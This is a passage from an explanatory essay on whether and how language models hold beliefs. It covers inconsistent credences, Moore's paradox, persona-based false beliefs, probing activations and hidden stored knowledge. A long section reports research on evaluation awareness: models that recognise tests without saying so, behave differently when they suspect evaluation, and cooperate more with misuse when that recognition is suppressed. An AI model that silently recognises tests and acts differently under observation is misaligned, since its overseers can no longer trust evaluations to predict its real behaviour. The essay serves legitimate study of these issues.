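Keeling and Street point out that a model can give different probabilities depending on whether it is asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" or "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" The questions mean the same thing, so there is no good reason to treat one answer rather than the other as the model's real credence. Averaging over several wordings at least avoids choosing one arbitrarily.

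Potash asked some questions in three forms, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The measured inconsistency varied across the three forms by 0.16 log-odds in GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 in Claude Haiku 5.5. Near 50%, 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash ran each form once, so these figures include ordinary variation between runs.

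Rewording a question also helps show whether a model's inconsistency changes with the wording or persists. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, 0.26. GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's persisted, so asking again wouldn't remove it. The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, but the samples were small and the uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap.

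Written reasoning changes what token probabilities measure. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare these probabilities with stated confidence, but their models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give "C" a high probability whatever its confidence was before. In the invoice example, "Yes" might have a probability close to 1 after 70 of the 100 pieces of reasoning and close to 0 after the other 30. The probability after any one piece would suggest near certainty, so seeing the 70–30 split requires the whole set.

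That 70% is also lower than the 0.90 from the one-word answers. Reasoning may have led the model to consider a software fault in some runs, which the one-word format left less room for. If so, the 70% is the better-considered answer, and the 0.90 is perhaps closer to the model's initial leaning before any reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more coherent. In Potash's test, the two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third. Rewording a question in ways that led a model to reason for longer made its answers neither more nor less coherent. This is compatible with *ConfidenceBench*'s finding that effort generally improves calibration, since answers can be closer to the truth without being more coherent.

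### Asserting and believing

A model that answers in the way Evans described will give the same answer to "Is the date wrong?" and "Do you believe that the date is wrong?" But a model that learned in training to disclaim beliefs could answer yes to the first and no to the second, which amounts to saying "The date is wrong, but I don't believe that it is."

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence like "The date is wrong, but I don't believe it is" can be true and yet absurd to assert. A date can be wrong without the speaker believing it, but asserting that it is wrong implies that the speaker does believe it, which the second half of the sentence denies. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

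Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how 12 models judge sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They attributed each sentence to a speaker called Robin and asked whether what she said made sense, using 200 propositions and five wordings of the question, with reasoning on and off. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. Reasoning lowered acceptance in every model family, but by very different amounts.

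Changing the form of the sentence had little effect on acceptance, while changing what Robin was doing had a large one. When she was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without. For an ordinary sentence in the same classroom setting, it rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The classroom alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the first half.

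Zheng and colleagues then tested the link between situations and statements in both directions. In one set of prompts, the models rated how likely Robin was to say various things in a given situation. In another, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't help believing that it isn't. Most models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". When the prompt gave this as her statement, they often rated the same situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning on, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had ruled out the statement, depending on the model family.

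This resembles Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name, where what he can recall depends on the direction of the question. The models' written reasoning suggests why it happens here. When given no context, they rejected the sentence in 70% of the traces by citing Moore's paradox or a rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, although they caution that written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation. The study shows that a model can answer a question about belief correctly by recalling a rule, without working out what the speaker believes. Because the study concerns judgements about Robin, it doesn't show whether a model believes what it asserts itself.

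### The model and the character it plays

"You" in a question to an assistant normally refers to a named character, such as Qwen or Claude. Anthropic calls it an open question whether a model contains any source of agency beyond its assistant character. The model may also have learned facts about that character, including mistakes the character supposedly makes. If so, the model could answer questions about the world as the character would.

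*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an attempt to distinguish believing something from believing that one's character believes it. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 artificial documents stating that Qwen3 holds a particular false belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid. They then asked the trained model eight questions about the fact and eight about Qwen's supposed error, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 10.

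They repeated this under five conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation. Two prompts told the model it was Qwen, one told it it was Claude, one asked it to play Qwen, and the last condition had no prompt. Under all five, the model accepted that Qwen had the false belief. The model itself stated the falsehood more often when the prompt told it it was Qwen or asked it to play Qwen. In one pair of replies, chosen to show the contrast, it said that the complex can work without lipoic acid when answering as Qwen, and that it can't when answering as Claude.

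The weights were the same in both cases, so a direct question under one name would have given a misleading picture of what the model could report under another. The model adopted falsehoods much less when they were harmful, as with a claim that the toxic gas nickel carbonyl forms only in industrial conditions. The effect also hardly appeared for one harmless falsehood, about haemoglobin. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen had the false belief but didn't adopt the belief itself.

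A second experiment taught the model facts from 2025 along with the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. The model then declined to answer questions about those facts 5% or 6% of the time as Qwen, 2% as Claude, and 17% when asked to play Qwen. In some of these refusals, the model may have had the information but withheld it because the character wasn't supposed to have it.

The researchers had expected a stronger effect and consider the result largely negative, since the model often gave the true answer even though it accepted that Qwen would get the question wrong. They think the model may have read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act a part. To test this, they propose training the model to believe it is a particular character and then questioning it without a system prompt. If it still gave the character's false answers, an instruction in the prompt couldn't be the reason.

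## Answers that depend on reading the input

Whether the invoice's date is possible depends partly on the email, so the model could have worked out the answer while reading the email, while writing the summary, or only when the user asked. A model processes text in a fixed order, which limits what it could have worked out at each point.

### Why a question leaves earlier activations unchanged

Suppose the email, the request for a summary and the summary take up the first 300 tokens of a conversation, and the question about the date takes up tokens 301 to 312. Write *a*(*i*, *l*) for the activations at token *i* after layer *l*. At the start, *a*(*i*, 0) depends only on which token it is and where it stands. Each layer then computes

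*a*(*i*, *l*) = *F*ₗ(*a*(1, *l* − 1), *a*(2, *l* − 1), …, *a*(*i*, *l* − 1))

The list ends at *i* because attention in these models reaches only backwards. After one layer, the activations at token 300 depend only on tokens 1 to 300. Each later layer combines activations that depend only on those tokens, so the same is true at every layer. The question starts at token 301, so it can't affect them. In practice, the software usually stores what later tokens will need from the earlier ones instead of recomputing it.

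The activations at a question token, such as token 312, depend on all 312 tokens so far, including those of the email. Attention weights each earlier token by how well its activations match those of the later token. At the word "possible" in the question, attention might give a lot of weight to "31" and "April", which received little weight while the model was writing the summary.

Word order matters too. The invoice says "31 April", so the model processes "31" before the month. The activations at "31" can't represent the date as impossible, and they don't change when the model processes "April". Only the activations at "April" and later tokens can represent the date as impossible. If that information first appears after layer 40 of a 60-layer model, later tokens can use it only from layer 41 onwards.

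All this assumes that the earlier text stays unchanged. Some chat software deletes the model's written reasoning from previous turns before it passes on the next question. The model then has to reprocess everything after the deleted text, and it can't use anything that appeared only there. A model could note the bad date while planning its summary and still have to work out again that the date is wrong when the user asks.

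### Retrieval and fresh inference

In retrieval, some token before the question already carries the conclusion that the date is impossible, and the question tokens draw on it through attention. In fresh inference, the earlier tokens carry only the premise that the invoice is dated 31 April. After the question arrives, the model combines this premise with the length of April, which comes from its weights. The model can also work out a conclusion again instead of retrieving the one it has already reached.

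| What happened | Was the conclusion there before the question? | What the reply depends on | If researchers remove the earlier conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Yes | The earlier conclusion | The reply changes, unless the model can work the answer out again |
| Fresh inference that bypasses an earlier conclusion | Yes | The date and the length of April | The reply stays the same |
| Fresh inference with no earlier conclusion | No | The date and the length of April | There is nothing to remove |

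Even if the model retrieves a conclusion it had already formed, that conclusion may not have been an activated belief during the summary. It could have formed when the model processed the word "April" and influenced nothing until the user asked.

### Testing for an earlier conclusion

The most direct test is to look for the conclusion in the activations from before the question. The question can't alter these, so researchers can take the reading from the same run in which they later ask it. But a probe might detect the premises instead of the conclusion. If it has access to both "31" and "April", it might learn to do the calendar check itself. Researchers could train it on 31 April and 31 June and then test it on 30 February, which a probe that had only learned those pairs would miss. If the probe finds nothing, the conclusion may still be at another token or layer, or in a form that this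 kind of probe can't detect.

Researchers can also remove the conclusion from the email's activations before asking the question. A fall in the probability of "impossible" from 0.97 to 0.40 would suggest retrieval if two controls hold. The model must still be able to report the invoice's date and the length of April, and removing a random pattern of the same size must make no difference. If the probability stays at 0.96, the result is harder to interpret because the model may normally use the earlier conclusion but recompute it when it is missing.

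One way to prevent this is to stop the question and answer tokens from attending to the date. The researchers who studied coin tosses similarly hid the early outcomes from all tokens after the record. If the model still says the date is impossible, it must be using information carried by tokens after the date. But the summary may repeat "31 April", so researchers would have to hide that too, and other tokens might carry traces of the date.

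When the question comes before the email, it can influence how the model processes every word of the email. If the model is right 97% of the time with the question first and 70% with the question last, its ordinary reading of the email probably skips an inference that the question would have prompted. Equal scores provide very little evidence, because the model might make the inference easily in either order. The question-first version also helps check the probe. If the probe can't find the conclusion even when the model has read the email in order to judge the date, its failure in the ordinary version is only weak evidence that the model didn't reach the conclusion there.

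Finally, researchers can copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy, and let the original continue without the question. This solves one problem for Chalmers's thought logging, because the question can't affect the run being logged. They could make a copy after each sentence of the summary to find when the model can first answer correctly. They could also compare the copy's answer with what the original does next, such as scheduling a reminder for 31 April. But each copy might work out the answer only when asked, so the replies show when the answer became available, which could be well before the original run reached it, if it ever did.

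### What models work out as they read

Researchers have been trying for several years to read the situation a text describes from a model's activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used, among other texts, passages about beakers of coloured liquid. Each passage began by listing every beaker's contents. To predict a beaker's final contents, a probe averaged the activations of the words that gave its *initial* contents and chose the best match among all its possible final contents.

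This works only because the study used the encoders of BART and T5, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. The activations for the words that give a beaker's first contents can therefore also reflect what happened to the beaker later. In a model that reads from left to right, those activations are computed without any information from later in the passage.

A probe's success also doesn't show what the model does with the information. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had recovered a fair amount of information about described situations, but found that the models' predictions suggested the models either didn't capture the situation or didn't use it. Another early example Chalmers cites is 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, part of a line of research on how models connect an object with, say, the box it is in when nothing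 moves.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If a model kept track of every box as it read, its activations should contain the contents of all seven by the end, but if it worked out the contents only when prompted, they should contain only those of the box named in that sentence.

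The researchers trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished last sentence. They tested both sets on the final word, "the". For objects that the text mentioned, the first set was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing at the full stop before the last sentence, when the model hadn't yet read which box would be named, gave no better results.

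Tang and colleagues also traced how the models find an object. When the text says someone puts a watch into Box 1, the model immediately links the watch with the box. When the last sentence names Box 1, attention at that token finds the earlier mention of the box and passes on the object's position. Attention at the final word then uses this position to find "watch" and raises its score as the next word. The answer therefore combines retrieval with new inference, because the model had already linked the watch with the box but assembled the list of the box's contents only after the question.

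Removing an object works less well. The models attach a tag to the removed object, which makes them less likely to name it when asked about any box. The researchers predicted several kinds of error from this mechanism and then found them in the models' answers.

The models tested were from 2023 and 2024 and completed a sentence without written reasoning, so newer ones may do better. Tang and colleagues also suspect that a model has little need to keep a running record in this task, since the text names every object and the model can look back to find it.

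Models draw some conclusions without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report published with the model, describes a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. An early version of the model answered in Russian. By the word "next" in the user's first sentence, an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, already described the text as Russian, and an internal feature associated with Russia had become active. In four other conversations, each involving a different language, the model also represented the user's presumed language long before replying in it.

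The researchers chose these five conversations because the model had switched languages, so they can't be used to estimate how often it makes such guesses. They do suggest a reason why the result differs from the one with the boxes. A model needs some idea of the user's language for whatever it writes next, but it needs the contents of Box 1 only if someone asks about them. By the same reasoning, a model summarising an email may have little reason to check the date.

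### Asking whether a conversation was a test

Most of the recent research on this problem concerns a model's belief that the conversation is a test. Developers test models to predict how they will behave in ordinary use, and the prediction may fail if a model recognises the test and acts differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Like the judgement about the invoice, it depends on the text of the conversation, but it can't be checked against a calendar, and the clues may build up over many turns.

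*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to classify transcripts as evaluations or real use. The best model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose a model gives three evaluations scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real conversations 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The evaluation has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

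AUC measures only how well the scores rank evaluations above real conversations. A model that gave every evaluation a 0.99 probability of being a test and every real conversation 0.98 would have a perfect AUC of 1, even though its probabilities for the real conversations would be far too high.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made the comparison harder. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) collected real coding sessions from the institute's staff, then had a simulator run the same kinds of tasks, with another model playing the user and supplying the results of the tested model's actions. They questioned the models in two ways. In one, they put a real and a simulated transcript in a single message and asked which was more likely to be from an evaluation. In the other, they used the method of asking in a copy, loading a finished transcript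 as the model's own conversation and adding a question at the end.

With ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling the pairs apart, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models did better when the simulated task gave them an unusual opportunity to sabotage safety research. When the researchers asked at the end of single transcripts, the models called real sessions evaluations about as often as simulated sessions with ordinary tasks. The real sessions matter as a baseline for the same reason as asking about an invoice dated 30 April. A model would do no better than chance at telling the transcripts apart whether it suspected none of them or all of them equally.

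Success at this task doesn't show that the model had the thought while it was working. In the paired comparison, the model needn't have taken part in either conversation, so it may have no earlier judgement to retrieve. When the question comes at the end of its own conversation, the model can look back over all of it. If a tool returns an implausible result in turn 12, the model could later cite that result as a sign of a test, but the result couldn't have affected what the model did in turn 3. The question also introduces the possibility of a test, which the model may never have considered. As with Evans's question about a third world war, the model can answer by looking at the evidence, whatever it thought before.

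Asking the question in a copy of the conversation made after each turn would at least remove the later clues. It would show how much the model could have worked out by turn 3, but not whether it had done so before being asked.

### Counting spontaneous remarks

Researchers can search a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about tests, which avoids suggesting the idea to it. Souly and colleagues had a language model do the search, then manually checked the passages it flagged. Across their test scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases when it did not write out its reasoning and 17.1% when it did, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked the models to pick out the sabotage tests, the preview did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some comparisons.

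The count depends partly on which versions of a conversation it includes. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often did when the tested model became suspicious. A count based only on the final version would omit those suspicions, so the researchers also recorded whether suspicion appeared in any version and in what share of versions.

The gap between the two measures was wider for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's finding that Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test conversations when asked afterwards and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

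These four figures are hard to interpret because they fit two different explanations, as the earlier formula for mentioning the invoice's date helps to show. If both models recognised during the task every test that they identified afterwards, Opus 4.5 commented on 88% of the tests it recognised (11.0 out of 12.5) and Opus 4.6 on 5% (2.3 out of 45.5). If both models instead commented on 88% of the tests they recognised, recognition during the task fell from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 2.6% for Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 worked out nearly all of its later answers when asked.

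*Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses part of the problem by separating how recognisable a test is from how readily a model acts on recognising it. If a model rarely gives some response, the test may be realistic, or the model may recognise the test and behave as usual. A single count can't distinguish the two.

A direct question such as "Is this a test?" also fails to distinguish between believing that a prompt looks like a test question and believing that someone intends to evaluate the model. A student doing a practice paper at home knows that it contains test questions without thinking that anyone is examining the student. Donnelly and colleagues counted remarks about each belief separately. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B remarked that the prompt looked like a test question in 34.5% of responses and never mentioned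 an intention to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it commented on a test-like question in 0.5% of responses and on an intention to evaluate in 14.0%.

### Looking for the recognition inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's activations for signs that it recognised something it never put into words, and can do so before anyone asks it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. The researchers applied it to the colon after "Assistant", just before each of the model's turns, because the model often stores information about its coming response there. After removing conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring, they had another model check the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview thought the conversation was a test.

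Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no sign of recognition, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed recognition in some form, most of it unspoken. As a check, the researchers took about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company. Seven, or about 0.3%, had an internal sign of recognition, and none had a spoken one. This suggests that false alarms are rare in ordinary coding, but the test scenarios were often dramatic, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real work might produce more false alarms.

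In one scenario, the model was a credit union's assistant, and a user's messages about adding a beneficiary to their accounts contained hints that they might be suicidal. The model gently offered crisis resources, and its reasoning treated the user as a person in distress. The verbaliser's descriptions of the same conversation mentioned an AI safety test. If they are right, the model also represented the conversation as a test but did not write this in its reasoning or its reply.

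Unspoken recognition appeared in a much larger share of conversations than of turns. When each conversation the model saw is counted separately, 28.7% had some. Most investigations, counted as a whole, also had some, but certain investigations ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly. Recognition during a debrief doesn't show that the model had recognised anything during the task.

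*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party web page about the system card, divides the 7.6% of turns into 6.5% with only an internal sign, 0.8% with only an explicit remark, and 0.3% with both. If these figures are right, the verbaliser detected recognition in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned it. The verbaliser may have missed some cases. But because it read the activations before the turn began, the model could also have had the thought later, while reasoning, which would be a fresh inference made without any outside question.

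Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that either announced a test or described the same situation without mentioning one. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Both methods flagged the credit union scenario and three other examples, so that scenario is better supported than most. In its June 2026 report on the later model Mythos 5, Anthropic again describes significant evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words.

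A version of the removal test gives some evidence that the recognition was in use. When the researchers weakened activation patterns related to tests and monitoring in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the model made fewer remarks about evaluation and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because it cooperated more with misuse. Weakening random patterns had smaller or no clear effects. These results are averages over many conversations, so they can't establish whether the recognition was in use in any particular one.

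### When the measures disagree about the same prompt

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' internal readings with their spoken remarks on each prompt. They built a probe for each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, every probe separated real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUC above 0.7. The two sets also differ in subject and style, which weakens this result as evidence that the models recognized the test.

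The models rarely commented on the test. Another model rated 3,000 responses from each of them for signs of awareness, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero. The probe's reading hardly predicted the ratings, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer.

The correlation is low partly because these remarks are so rare. If 5% of responses contain one, even a probe that ranked every such response above all the others would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38. A comparison with random directions in the activations is more informative. In four of the six models, the best random direction did at least as well as the probe. Even so, adding the probe's pattern to the activations could make models talk about evaluation more often. A pattern can therefore influence what a model says when researchers strengthen it, yet still be a poor guide to what the model represents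 without that intervention.

Asking a model a question can also change what a probe detects in its internal activity. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an informal write-up of a personal project, compares probes built for Google's Gemma 3 models with and without an instruction to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment. The instruction made the probe worse for the model with 1 billion parameters and much better for the one with 4 billion, where the most informative layer also moved from the first to one near the end. The instruction makes the model classify the text, so the probe may detect the model working out its answer. To learn what a model represents when nobody has asked, researchers have to leave the instruction out of the conversations they are studying, as the project did when it counted spontaneous remarks about being tested. Gemma 4 31B made such remarks on 11 of 200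 test prompts, while the probe classified 173 of the 200 as tests.

### A model trained to mark its recognition

None of these methods gives researchers the correct answer for a particular prompt, which they would need to check a probe. Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply one by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign "§" to its final answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, the X100 series, that does this. Further training removed remarks about evaluation and the sign from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its final answers.

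When told in the system prompt that it was an X100 model, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, 5.0% on HarmBench and 14.8% in a collection of real conversations. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the MMLU rate to 0.1%. The MMLU rate stayed at 98.3% when the model was told that it was in deployment, perhaps because the questions still looked like exam questions.

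The sign is a better label than the name of the dataset, but it may not show whether an ordinary model would have recognized the test. The original Qwen model commented on test-like questions in only 34.5% of its MMLU responses. Some of the difference between it and the trained model could be recognition that the original didn't mention. But training a model to mark every test may also lead it to check each prompt for evidence of one, as a question placed before the text might.

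The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They tested ten probes, activation oracles, and a method called the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely. They built all of them on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Predictions were best from activations just before the reasoning began. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the lens, and 0.63 for the best oracle. On one set, none of the three was clearly better than chance.

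Some of the higher scores may reflect the form of the prompt. In one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A method that merely distinguished those two words could appear to detect the model's recognition that it was in a test, even though it had found only a clue from which the model could infer this.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't yet reliable. The sign usually stayed the same when they reran a prompt, so the prompt must largely determine it, and the methods failed to extract that information. But the researchers may also have been looking for a conclusion that the model hadn't reached yet. Before it starts reasoning, the model might represent only that the prompt has four lettered options. It might conclude that it is in a test only later, when it reaches the answer and has to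 decide whether to add the sign. A probe applied before then would correctly find no such conclusion.

Their attempts to shift the model's activations towards deployment fit this possibility, at least for exam questions. The shift reduced how often the sign appeared from 14.8% to 0.9% in the real conversations, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. The model may have reached the conclusion again from the question's format, or the shift may have been too weak to remove that conclusion.

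## Stored knowledge that a direct question does or does not bring out

When a user asks how many days April has, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to answer from its weights. The weights may store the answer itself or only facts that imply it. Models also store some information that they never state, even when a user asks for it directly.

### Conclusions that no training document stated

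Models can sometimes state facts that none of their training documents stated. In *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on about 25,000 examples. These gave distances and directions between well-known cities and five places identified only by a number. City 50337, for instance, was Paris, and one example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the numbered one, and the distances included some random error, so no single example was enough to identify the city.

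The researchers then asked ten fine-tuned models which city the number stood for, without letting them reason in writing. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use this information to answer a question about the city's food. When asked to pick a common food there from a list whose wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

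Treutlein and colleagues think the models identified Paris during fine-tuning rather than when someone asked. They gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning it, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. A model that can't identify the cities from examples in its prompt probably couldn't do so by recalling memorised examples while answering.

This is a good argument that the models had learned something about the city's location before the question, but it doesn't show that they had stored the name. Fine-tuning rewarded them only for predicting distances and directions, which requires something like a position on a map. They could have first inferred "Paris" from that position when asked, and since all five hidden cities were famous, a rough position would have been enough for a good guess. In that case, the position was a dispositional belief, which the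 models used whenever they predicted a distance, and the belief that City 50337 is Paris was only implicit.

The models were worse at reporting some other things they had learned. In one task, each model trained on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to detect with 90% confidence. The models seldom stated the bias accurately. But those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. In another task, the examples came from two unnamed arithmetic rules. The models picked the right pair of rules more often than chance but were usually wrong, perhaps because information without a label is hard to bring out with a question.

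*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, asked fine-tuned models about their own behaviour. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), the models could describe behaviours that their training examples demonstrated but never described. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that can then state, "The code I write is insecure."

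Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked such self-descriptions as they retrained GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it first on data known to make models harmful in areas well beyond the subject of the training, and then on data known to reverse this. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did.

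It is less clear that these models believed anything about themselves before someone asked. A person can interrupt others often and realise it only when a friend points it out. Likewise, a question might lead a model that writes insecure code to describe that habit for the first time. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations was enough to reproduce the effect. A change that simple could make the idea of insecurity more prominent in whatever the model writes, including its description of itself, without giving it a stored belief on the subject. If the model warned users, unprompted, to have its code checked, that would be better evidence of a belief.

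Self-descriptions can also be accurate without self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports strong correlations between models in how often they agree with various questions. A model could therefore describe itself fairly accurately by describing language models in general. The paper examines how each model's behaviour differs from the others' and concludes that deployed models describe themselves generically and lack self-knowledge, though they might acquire it with training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also states that the ability Betley and colleagues found is unreliable in models that haven't been trained for it.

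### Failures of access

A direct question can fail to bring out stored information because the question doesn't lead the model to it (a failure of access) or because the model can reach the information but doesn't state it (a failure of report). Either way, the user may get the same wrong answer or the same "I don't know."

To establish a failure of access, researchers need evidence that the information is there even though the model doesn't give it as an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for this evidence in how well a model ranks possible answers. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each a score, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

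knowledge = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The scores can be external, computed from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than any external score does.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

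| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of giving this answer | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
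| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A user who asks the question will get "BMW" about three times in four. Asking about each candidate in turn works somewhat better, but the model then accepts four of the six. Only the probe ranks both correct answers highest, but it gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct. Like the AUC in tests of evaluation awareness, this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect "knowledge" of a fact without having anything like a high credence in it.

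The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average across the three models tested, the internal score measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models evidently differ widely in how much of their information they can express.

The researchers also drew 1,000 answers to each question. In 9% of the questions, the model never gave the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect one once the researchers had added it to the list. The probe is unlikely to have picked out the added answer just because it was the only one the model hadn't written. The probe had learned what correct answers look like from those the model gave most readily, which should have made it rank an answer the model never gave lower.

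These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers used only one wording per question, although their definition requires testing every paraphrase. A different question might have brought out some of the hidden answers. Information that only the researchers' probe ever uses also fails the reliance criterion for belief. In that case, the model contains the information that Volvo makes the bus, but its answers and behavior fit the belief that BMW makes it.

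In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested newer and larger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, for example by continuing the article from just before the fact appeared. They counted the fact as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but a quarter to a third of them did not count as known when the models answered without written reasoning.

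Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would count as storing 99% of the facts and knowing 66%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect of the definitions. A fairer comparison uses the questions that follow the order of the article, on which GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored. That leaves about one in six that it could supply in context but not when asked.

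Rare facts were particularly hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Facts that come out only after reasoning

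Written reasoning let the reasoning models in this study produce 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't appear to have stored. This difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. Recalling where Oasis played their first gig, for example, involves no steps to reason through.

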